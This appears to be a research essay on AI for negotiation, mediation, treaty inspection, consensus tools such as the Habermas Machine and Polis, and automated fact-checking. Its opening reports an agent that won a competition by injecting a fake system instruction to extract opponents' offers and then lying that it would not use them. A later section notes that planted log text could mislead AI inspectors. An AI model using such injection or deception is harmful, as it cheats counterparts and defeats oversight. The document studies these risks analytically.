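Inject+Voss, the agent that claimed the most value, cheated by sending its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening one to their "best and final". It promised that it wouldn't see the answers, then used them to bargain. A government whose agent might fall for this would be unwise to tell the agent the government's real bottom line, but an agent that doesn't know the bottom line can't search properly for a deal.

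These were simulations in which the agents had invented goals and nobody had to live with the results. Every agent in the competition's first version also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the competition shows little about what happens when one side has better AI. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more. In one example, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent committed to $900.

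AI agents can also negotiate too rigidly. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators and found that the models kept to the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, whatever their bargaining power, while people adjusted to the other side. In the dispute over the prize, such a model might insist on a share near 0.7 and lose a deal at 0.6.

### AI mediators with human parties

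In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked 164 people to play a seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey to a buyer, played by an AI. Each pair argued by chat about a refund, two hostile reviews and who should apologise, and either side could walk away.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI (GPT-5) | 55 | 47.3% |
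| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The AI might have cut the failure rate by as much as 25 percentage points or raised it by as much as 11, compared with having no mediator.

The AI suggested trade-offs more often than the human mediators did, at 38% of its opportunities compared with 7%, and its suggestions were more specific. In one dispute it proposed that the buyer post a brief apology and that the seller take down a review and give a 20% store credit. A human mediator, by contrast, told the two sides that both would have to compromise. When buyer and seller cared about different things, disputes mediated by the AI seemed to end with more combined value for the two, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

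The seller could earn a bonus of at most $3, so the stakes were tiny. More importantly, the mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue. Parties in a real dispute may hide this, so the experiment removed much of the difficulty of mediation.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared AI with professional mediators, a tougher standard than untrained people. In the study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, noise and guests. After a conversation of 8 to 10 minutes, the students' trust in the mediator had risen about as much with the AI as with the professionals. The AI's estimates of what the students wanted had 36% less error than the professionals' estimates.

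But the AI agreed with people too much. Affirming remarks appeared in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% of the professionals' messages. Students who talked to the AI came to see the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a professional came to see them as less important. The AI may therefore have hardened the positions of the students who used it. In a second study, new instructions cut the share of its messages with affirming remarks to 16.8%. Neither study tested whether the preparation led to better terms, because the measures were mostly the students' own reports of how they felt.

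An AI could also help in many disputes without matching a professional, because the parties may otherwise get no preparation. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped serious preparatory talks in civil cases and 61% did so in family cases.

### Where the stakes are real

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan, which is decent evidence that the agents save money or time. But Walmart can sue a supplier that breaks its contract, and states have no court where they can do this for most of their agreements. Success with suppliers therefore doesn't show that the same agents would help states.

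There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which two states let an AI bargain or mediate between them. Diplomats may well use chatbots to prepare for talks, and the public record could miss early uses because talks are often secret. The US Air Force's research office helped fund the jersey experiment, which shows some official interest, but funding research is a much smaller step than running a government pilot.

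### An agreement to slow AI down

Suppose two AI companies, or two states, would each rather pause together than race. Say a joint pause is worth 10 to each of them and a race is worth 4. A side that secretly keeps training while the other pauses gets 14 if nobody notices. If the other side notices, the pause collapses and both race. Cheating has a higher expected value than pausing unless the chance of detection is at least 40%, since 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10. If a secret lead would bring lasting dominance and is worth 104, the chance of detection has to be at least 94% to remove the incentive to cheat.

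A more skilful negotiator doesn't change any of these numbers. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the period before advanced AI arrives and argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A state that expects AI to make its rival unbeatable is like the defender who will have nothing left to bargain with next year.

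Bargaining tools could still help by finding agreements that leave less to gain from cheating. The two sides could pause for one month at a time, with each month depending on the last inspection, so that an undetected breach would bring only a short lead. The leader could also give the other side access to its models in return for a longer pause. The sides would have to settle what counts as a training run, who inspects it, and what happens if a third company refuses to join. If that took a year by ordinary methods, the models might have outgrown the limits before anyone signed. (Companies might also need a regulator's permission, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.)

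All of this helps only if some affordable inspection would catch enough cheating. Otherwise, faster negotiation produces an agreement that neither side should trust.

### AI inspectors

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI could serve as an arms inspector that both sides trust not to leak what it sees. For a pause on AI training, an inspection might go like this:

1. The two sides agree on a question, such as whether any training run used more than a set amount of computing power.
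2. The company under inspection gives the AI its training logs, chip records and electricity bills inside a sealed environment.
3. The AI looks for gaps and asks for missing records.
4. It reports its answer and how sure it is that it saw enough. The other side learns nothing else.
5. The program deletes the records.

Companies that would never show a rival their training methods might accept this. But the sealed environment can only show which program ran, not that the records were true or complete, and an undeclared data centre won't appear in them. The company could also plant text in its own logs to mislead the inspector, much as Inject+Voss tricked its opponents. Neither side will want an inspector that the other trained unless it can reliably test the model for hidden loyalties.

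AI inspection would therefore have to work alongside older methods such as satellite images, counts of chip sales, visits by human inspectors and protection for whistleblowers. AI could help with these too, for example by comparing a data centre's power use with the work its operator claims it is doing.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also think that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce parts of a treaty. That would address the commitment problem more directly than inspection does. But it could also lock in a bad agreement, and similar technology could make extortion easier.

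### Who will pay, and how to measure success

A company that buys billions of dollars' worth of goods has a strong reason to pay for a better negotiating agent, so a funder would add little by supporting that work. Inject+Voss came from someone who reported working for a firm that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. Secure hardware also has commercial uses, because many customers want AI to work on private data.

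Diplomatic negotiation tools have fewer buyers than business ones, and foreign ministries are likely to adopt them more slowly. The market for AI treaty inspectors looks even weaker, because much of the benefit would go to people outside the agreement and the companies under inspection have little reason to pay for them. On this evidence, verification is more neglected than negotiation, and it matters more for a pause.

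Negotiation tools are fairly easy to score in a laboratory. Researchers who set each side's payoffs can calculate the best possible deal and measure how much of its value an agent captured. They should also count how often the agent leaks secrets or exceeds its limits. The share of talks that end in a deal is a poor measure by itself, because the agent that overspent on the iPhone still reached a deal. A useful benchmark would also give agents reasons to lie and opponents who try to trick them.

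A trial with real stakes could start with disputes over rental deposits. Researchers could offer AI mediation to a random half of the landlords and tenants, then check how many settled, on what terms, and whether the landlord had paid three months later. Treaties can't be tested this way, because there are few of them and nobody could tell what would have happened without the AI.

Inspection is easier to test in advance. One team could hide a forbidden training run among a company's real logs, and an AI inspector could try to find it. After many rounds, the team could compare the share of hidden runs it caught with the 40% needed in the mild case and the 94% needed in the severe one. The test should also count false alarms. If an inspector wrongly accuses an honest company 5% of the time, twelve monthly inspections have a 46% chance of producing at least one false accusation, which could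 end the pause. Two companies could run this test on each other's old logs before either agreed to a pause.

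## Can AI help large groups find common ground?

A negotiation usually has a few parties who each know roughly what they want. In a large group, often nobody knows what the members think or which proposals most of them could accept. If eighty households that share a courtyard voted on a parking ban, they would learn how many want one, but they might not learn that nearly everyone would accept a ban with an exception for deliveries.

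Some countries look for common ground through citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people discuss an issue over several meetings. These are slow and expensive, and only a small group can take part. Two AI tools are meant to include more people at a lower cost. The Habermas Machine writes new statements for a group to approve, while Polis identifies statements people have already written that appeal to different camps.

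### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's system takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they could debate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five, who spent roughly 15 minutes on each question:

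1. *Opinions.* Each person privately writes a short paragraph, 65 words on average.
2. *Drafts.* A language model reads all the paragraphs and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. *Predicted votes.* A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. *Simulated election.* A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The program repeats the process to produce several statements.
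5. *Real vote.* The participants rank these statements, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. *Criticism and revision.* Each person privately criticises the favourite. The machine writes new versions, the group votes again, and everyone then chooses between the original favourite and the revised one.

The voting rule tends to reward compromise. Suppose the second model predicts that five neighbours would rank three drafts like this:

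| Neighbours | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ban all parking | Allow deliveries only | Keep parking |
| 2 | Keep parking | Allow deliveries only | Ban all parking |
| 1 | Allow deliveries only | Ban all parking | Keep parking |

"Allow deliveries only" has the fewest first choices, but it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two. The rule, called the Schulze method, picks the draft that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. It also prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

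According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. This makes the second model's accuracy important. If it misunderstands people who write in non-standard English, it will cast the wrong votes for them, and a draft they would have liked may never reach the real vote.

### What the experiments found

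The experiments involved 5,734 British adults, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as the mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more when the researchers adjusted for length.

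This was a modest win over human mediators who had some training but were not professionals. Neither the machine's statements nor the mediators' went through a round of criticism. The machine's main advantage was speed, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

More surprisingly, groups became less divided after using the machine. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, rose by about eight percentage points on average. This is equivalent to one in every five groups of five people moving from a 3–2 split (a 20-point gap) to a 4–1 split (a 60-point gap). In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

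In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. Reading other people's views therefore isn't enough by itself, but the experiment doesn't show how the machine compares with a good conversation. The machine may not be essential, because groups seemed to converge in much the same way when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. This suggests that the benefit may come from working on a shared statement, whether a person or a machine writes it.

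The team then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to be representative of the British population. They discussed nine issues over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

If the machine's statements leaned towards one side, they might have pushed people that way. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence of this (p = 0.15), but their estimate was in that direction and the test was too small to rule out a modest effect. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so the results can't show whether people would have shifted the same way with a human mediator.

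Google DeepMind built the system and ran these tests, so an independent replication is worth paying for. Evidence from related tools is mixed on whether AI changes minds. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested better wording to one person in a heated political conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, but neither changed their position on the policy they discussed.

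In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised another criticism, that participants may have liked the machine because they trusted it to be objective (MINT Lab, *Letter in Science (2025)*). People who misunderstand how its developers tuned it and chose its voting rule might give it too much credit.

### How Polis scores a statement

On Polis, people submit short comments and vote on other people's. The software fills in missing votes and places everyone on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. It then divides the map into opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis uses these groups to find statements that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach called *bridging*.

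For each group, the software calculates (people who agree + 1)/(people who voted + 2). The extra 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme result. For example, if only one person in a group has voted and that person agrees, the formula gives 67% instead of 100%. The software then multiplies the groups' results to get the statement's score.

Suppose a town has one opinion group of 800 people and another of 100, and everyone votes on two statements:

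| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in the large group | 720 of 800 | 520 of 800 |
| Agree in the small group | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Agree overall | 82% | 64% |
| Large group's result | 721/802 = 0.90 | 521/802 = 0.65 |
| Small group's result | 21/102 = 0.21 | 61/102 = 0.60 |
| Bridging score | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Statement A would easily win an ordinary vote, but statement B has the higher bridging score because most people in both groups accept it. A small group united against a statement can therefore keep the statement's score low, even if it is very popular with everyone else. This protects minorities but also gives them something close to a veto.

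The result depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups. If it had put all 900 people into one group, A would have scored 0.82 and B 0.64. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) criticises Polis for relying on a single division, since people who agree about taxes may disagree about housing.

They also point out that multiplication can favour lopsided support. For example, 60 people might approve a statement across two groups of 70 and 30. If 60% of each group approves, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 (leaving out the extra 1 and 2). If 30 people in the larger group and all 30 in the smaller group approve, the score rises to 0.43 × 1 = 0.43, even though most of the larger group is against the statement. Remesh, another platform, avoids this by using the lowest approval rate in any group, which is 0.60 in the first case and 0.43 in the second.

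One of their alternatives needs no fixed groups. It looks at every pair of people who approve a statement and asks how often the two disagree about other statements. If they differ on seven of ten, the pair adds 0.7 to the statement's total, and if they differ on only one, the pair adds 0.1. In tests on real votes, this was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's method. (Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X, also uses bridging and belongs with fact-checking.)

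### Has any of this led to a decision?

Polis has the best record of real use, and Taiwan is the usual example. Its developers made the software open source in response to requests from the Taiwanese government in 2016, according to Participedia's *Polis* (2023). Blair and colleagues write that Polis informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing, and that the United Nations used Remesh in its peacebuilding work in Libya.

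*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) goes further and says the tool has directly affected legislation, but the tool's builders helped write the paper. Informing a policy can mean anything from supplying its main terms to confirming what a ministry already planned. Measuring Polis's contribution would require comparing the final rules with what officials had intended before the votes came in.

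AI companies have also asked for public input, mostly on how their products should behave. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the results and found that the project rested on several assumptions that its teams largely shared but rarely stated. Moats and Ganguly encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps started by people outside the technology industry. Designing a procedure for public input is much easier than letting its result decide whether a company releases a model.

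Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused more on what AI could do for public deliberation than on decisions it has changed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI removes practical limits on how many people can take part. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also supports using AI to expand deliberation, but lists avoiding false consensus and keeping people in charge of the process among the problems that still need research. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

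Participants in the experiments had little reason to lie. If a deliberation could stop a data centre from being built, opponents of the data centre might misstate their views to move the group statement closer to their position. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, which helps a little because people gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they dislike a draft. But some people might learn to manipulate the result after using the system several times, even without understanding how it works.

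### Agreement is not truth

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a badly informed group may agree on a statement that is wrong. The British assembly also left out the stage in which citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts.

People can even agree on a policy because they hold opposite beliefs about it. Suppose an assembly votes on whether to require licences for the largest AI training runs. Half the members want strict licences and are 90% sure they will be strict. The other half want lax licences, to prevent a ban, and are 90% sure they will be lax. If each member gains 10 when the licences turn out as hoped and loses 15 when they don't, everyone expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5, so the vote is unanimous.

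But half of them must be wrong. If the two sides compared their evidence and both settled on 50%, everyone would expect to lose 2.5 (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5) and vote against the licences. A tool that only looks for statements people approve of would report a perfect consensus here. A crux finder could expose the problem by asking people what they expect the policy to do.

People can also approve a statement without changing their minds. In two thirds of the Habermas Machine's discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. But in 60% of discussions they also said their view hadn't changed. Some may have preferred the machine's wording to their own, or accepted the statement as a fair result.

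Tessler and colleagues accept this in their 2026 paper. They define common ground as what people will accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they believe it. They see the machine's statements as proposals to debate, not as binding decisions. The experiments measured people's positions immediately before and after the discussions, so it is also unclear how long any change of view lasts. A minister relying on such a statement would want to know whether people still supported it a few months later.

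### What happens to minority views

Compromise wording can hide a minority's objections. To check for this, the Habermas Machine's developers used software that places a text on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". On average, 29% of a group held the minority position, and the machine's first statements gave that position the same weight. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 36%. People's own positions were still more likely to move towards the majority than towards the minority.

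This is good evidence that the machine doesn't just repeat the majority's view, but the evidence covers only which side a statement leans towards. A statement could strike the right balance between the two sides and still leave out the minority's main reason. When 155 outsiders compared the machine's statements with those by human mediators, they found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

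Ordinary AI summaries seem to do worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models tend to under-represent minority positions when they summarise public comments. A council that pastes a thousand comments into a chatbot therefore shouldn't expect the balance the Habermas Machine achieved, because this process has no simulated vote or round of criticism.

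The Habermas Machine has been tested only on groups of up to five people, and its developers warn that a statement written to please thousands might be short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. However, if one person at each table holds a view and the tables' statements omit it, a view held by 100 people will be lost before any statements are combined.

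A simple remedy is to ask the AI to report disagreements as well. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that developers could instruct the Habermas Machine to describe where a group is divided. A statement such as "most of us want a ban, but nine households say they can't manage without a car" would be more useful to the courtyard committee than a vague one that all eighty households approve.

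### Do decisions about AI risk depend on public agreement?

Many of these decisions face bigger obstacles than public disagreement. A company can train a model without asking anyone, and two rivals that can't verify a pause can't trust each other to pause just because voters want them to. An article in The Living Library argues that hearing from more citizens does little when policymakers have no incentive to act on what they hear, and can make a process look legitimate without changing it.

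Public agreement matters more when a government needs support for a law, or when forecasts can't settle a dispute because it is about values. A minister can already learn from an ordinary poll that most voters are worried about AI, so a deliberation has to add something, such as a specific rule that people still accept after considering the objections.

These tools may help most in smaller groups whose members have the authority to adopt what they agree on. For instance, officials from thirty countries could use one to draft a shared definition of a serious AI incident. Tessler and colleagues suggest this kind of use in their 2026 paper, though they call it speculative and would leave the details of high-stakes agreements to ordinary negotiation.

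### What to fund, and how to score it

A funder would probably gain little time by paying for another general consensus tool. Polis is free, and Google DeepMind has published the Habermas Machine's questions and data. In the 2024 paper, the specially trained Habermas Machine did better than an ordinary version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that model is old, and current ones may need no special training. Those who would benefit, such as residents, local councils and international bodies, often have little money for technology. They may need help running a deliberation more than new software.

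Votes make it easy to measure how popular a consensus tool's statements are, but a developer who optimizes a tool only for popularity may end up with bland statements. Votes also don't measure whether a statement is accurate or whether anyone will act on it.

A better test would start with a decision someone has to make. A regulator drafting rules on reporting AI incidents could promise to adopt each recommendation or explain in writing why it won't. It could then assign 600 people at random to groups with an AI mediator, groups with a professional human mediator, and groups that only read the briefing papers. Researchers would check how well each group understood the facts and whether people in the minority found their reasons in the final statement. Three months later, they would ask whether participants still supported their group's statement. They could also show each statement to people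 who hadn't taken part and ask which of three draft rules it favoured. If these readers couldn't tell, the statement would be too vague for the regulator to use.

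## Does automated fact-checking work?

Since a consensus tool can report agreement on a false statement, checking facts is a separate job. Suppose a photograph of a flooded airport is spreading online with the caption "Our airport this morning. Typical of this government." An automated fact-checker would go through four steps:

1. *Choosing the claim.* The program picks out what it can check, which here is the place and the date. The remark about the government is an opinion.
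2. *Finding evidence.* It searches for older copies of the photograph, news reports and statements from the airport.
3. *Reaching a verdict.* It compares the claim with what it found. If a newspaper printed the same picture six years ago under another airport's name, the claim is false.
4. *Presenting the result.* It writes a short explanation with links, perhaps under a label such as "false".

A good fact-checking program often drops a post before finishing the check. Li and Bakker built one for X posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). It dropped 29% of the posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence.

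### How often is the verdict right?

AVeriTeC, a widely used open benchmark, contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). Each claim has one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence, which includes cherry-picking.

*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, October 2026) reported 76.9% accuracy on 491 of these claims. About 60% of the claims are false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would already score about 60%. The system's macro-F1, the plain average of its scores on each of the four labels, was only 47.7 out of 100. Each label's score is lowered both by missing the label and by using it wrongly. A system that scored 85 and 75 on the two common labels would have to average about 15 on the two rare ones to get 47.7.

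The rare labels are for unclear or slanted evidence. No system in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either label, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that the winner scored 33.17% on a stricter overall measure, which counted a verdict only if the system had found good enough evidence for it.

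Most errors seem to start with the search for evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov et al., 2026) found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when several systems were given evidence chosen by human annotators. Success in one field also carried over poorly to another. The best system on biomedical claims had a macro-F1 of 70 on those claims and about 31 on climate claims from social media. On the climate claims, a small model that saw no evidence was right 62% of the time and beat the systems that searched. It had probably learned what false climate posts sound like, which won't help much with a new kind of falsehood.

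These results understate what AI can do now, because the researchers mostly used older, small or free models. Better instructions also help. Chen and his co-authors gave GPT-4o mini a set of procedures adapted from the news agency AFP's guidelines for fact-checkers, and it scored 74.2%. The larger GPT-4o scored 70.8% without the procedures and cost more to run.

Another problem is that a human fact-check of the claim may already be online. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports that the evidence supplied to systems for some claims included human fact-checks of those same claims. A system that finds such an article can copy its verdict. This is useful to a reader, but it doesn't show how the system would handle a claim that nobody has checked.

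AVeriTeC also tests only part of a fact-checker's job. Professionals had already picked the claims, so the benchmark doesn't test choosing what to check. Its labels don't record how sure a checker should be or how much an error matters. A post that says 10,000 people marched when 9,000 did could get the same label as one that invents the march. And a correct label doesn't show that people who read it will be better informed.

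### Do readers end up with better beliefs?

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested automated fact-checking on 2,159 Americans. Participants judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw what an early version of ChatGPT said about each headline, some could choose whether to see it, some saw human fact-checks, and a control group saw no checks.

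| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 false headlines | 20 true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 3 |
| Unsure or wrong | 2 | 17 |

ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, while the human fact-checks did. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points. A developer who measured only its success rate on false headlines would have missed these effects on readers.

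The model is old, and newer ones would probably mislabel fewer true headlines. In a later study, *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand gave about 1,600 Americans fact-checks by newer AI systems, and beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in earlier studies of professional fact-checks. But when participants knew that a check came from Grok, the chatbot built into X, their reactions split along party lines. Errors are also still a danger. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites a study in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing. Showing people passages from the sources was safer.

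Conversation may correct false beliefs better than a fact-checking verdict does. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory each described the theory and the evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo. The AI argued against the theory with some participants and discussed an unrelated topic with the others. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average in the first group, and the drop was just as large two months later. About a quarter of that group ended up doubting their theory. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

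The AI could respond to each person's own evidence, which a label under a headline can't do. In a follow-up, the same researchers found that the effect disappeared when they told the AI to persuade people without using facts, which suggests that the facts caused the effect. But participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, and someone who distrusts AI may never start the conversation.

In a later experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans to discuss with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the theories. A change in belief therefore can't measure a fact-checker's success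 unless someone also checks the facts.

### How Community Notes picks a note

X has the largest public experiment in fact-checking, Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes with sources for posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, so this is another form of bridging. Polis sorts people into groups, but Community Notes places each rater on a scale and models every rating like this:

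rating = μ + user intercept + note intercept + (user factor × note factor)

Here μ is the average rating across the whole system, and the user intercept measures how generous a rater is. The two factors capture viewpoint. If a rater's factor and a note's factor have the same sign, the model predicts a higher rating. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, without data on raters' politics, but raters with negative factors turn out to lean left and those with positive factors lean right. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model has accounted for generosity and viewpoint.

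Suppose μ is 0.40 and 100 equally generous people, all with user intercepts of zero, rate two notes. Ninety lean right, with a factor of +1, and ten lean left, with a factor of −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, right-leaning raters | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Average rating, left-leaning raters | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Plain average of all 100 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Note factor | 0.40 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.15 | 0.45 |

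For note A, the model gives 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.95 for raters on the right and 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.40 = 0.15 for raters on the left. Its approval comes mostly from its raters' viewpoint, so its intercept is low. Note B has a slightly lower plain average, but viewpoint explains none of its approval. X's basic threshold for showing a note is an intercept of 0.40, so only B would appear.

The real system also pulls every note intercept towards zero. A note with many good ratings can overcome the pull, but a note with few ratings often can't. Notes that arrive late get fewer ratings, so they are less likely to appear even if they are just as good.

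There is decent evidence that Community Notes help. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and another that found reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But a true note will stay hidden if one camp dislikes it. Most notes never get enough ratings for a decision, and those that do typically wait about six hours, by which time many people have seen the post.

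### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write notes, but only people rate the notes. A new program must first submit 50 notes, which software checks for broken links, abuse and opinionated wording. After that, its daily limit depends on its success rate, which is the number of notes people approved minus the number rejected, as a share of its notes. A program with a 10% success rate can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

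Two evaluations reached opposite results on how often people approve these notes:

| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| One AI writer and people, same set of posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first row comes from R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* and the second from Li and Bakker. The first comparison favours AI because AI programs write about posts that many users have flagged, while people also write notes on obscure posts that few raters will see. The second favours people because they could write as soon as they saw a post, while the AI had to wait for enough flags. When both wrote about the same post, the human note came first 66% of the time.

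To get round this, Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right rated the AI's notes higher on average than the human ones. The gap was largest in the centre, at about 10 percentage points. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post and preferred one of them, it was the AI note 54.4% of the time. So the AI's notes were probably a little better by the raters' standards.

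Those standards differ from accuracy. Critical raters called the AI's notes biased or badly sourced less often than human notes, but called them incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%). The AI's most distinctive fault was writing unnecessary notes. In one example from the R Street Institute, an AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

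AI has since come to write most visible notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X, report that a single program they built wrote 52% in June. The program uses the company's Grok models, one of which was specially trained on what raters find helpful. Users still decide which notes appear, which was X's founding principle for the system, but the platform's owner now drafts about half of those notes.

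The extra notes mostly improve coverage. X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, and on 42% of the posts with a visible note, no person had proposed one. But as programs get better at winning raters' approval, a well-worded note with respectable links may be approved even if it is wrong. Volunteers who spend a minute or two on each rating may not notice the error.

### Who pays for fact-checking now?

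Platforms used to employ or pay professional fact-checkers, but several have cut back. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022, he laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Meta, long a major funder of outside fact-checkers, ended its programme in the United States in 2025 and introduced its own version of X's Community Notes. TikTok and YouTube have tried similar systems.

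Many people now ask chatbots to check facts. Renault and his co-authors counted about 1.7 million fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The two gave the same verdict only about half the time. Asking a chatbot costs the user almost nothing, so a funder would struggle to attract people to a separate general-purpose checker.

Philanthropic money is limited. Coefficient Giving scaled back a call for proposals that also covered "fact tracers", which follow a claim back to its first source, and versions of Community Notes in other fields. Researchers and hobbyists do much of the AI note-writing outside the program that X's owner runs. Li and Bakker's budget for AI models limited how many notes they could test.

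Automated fact-checking may be limited more by the supply of human reporting and fact-checking than by the software. AI note writers often cite Reuters, AFP and fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. If those organisations shrink, a program can still repeat their old checks, but it can't phone an airport to check a new claim. Paying for original reporting could therefore improve automated fact-checking more than paying for another program.

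### Rumours or safety reports?

Misinformation can affect AI policy. Forethought imagines a future version of Community Notes that covers the whole internet, and illustrates it with an article that blames data centres for water pollution that farms caused. A false story like that could decide a vote on where to build a data centre. It is much less likely to affect whether a company releases a model or joins a pause. Many public claims about AI risk are also forecasts or value judgements, which a fact-checker can't label true or false.

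Laboratories' safety reports are more relevant, because boards and regulators may rely on them when they make such decisions. Suppose a company reports that "independent testers found no dangerous cyber abilities". A tool could look up the testers' own account and find out which version of the model they tested, how long they had, and whether its safeguards were on. If they had four days with an earlier version, the company's sentence would be accurate but misleading, and the right label would be "cherry-picking". If the testers had published nothing, the right label would be "not enough evidence". Current systems do worst on these two labels, so a score of 76.9% on AVeriTeC is weak evidence of how well they would check a safety report.

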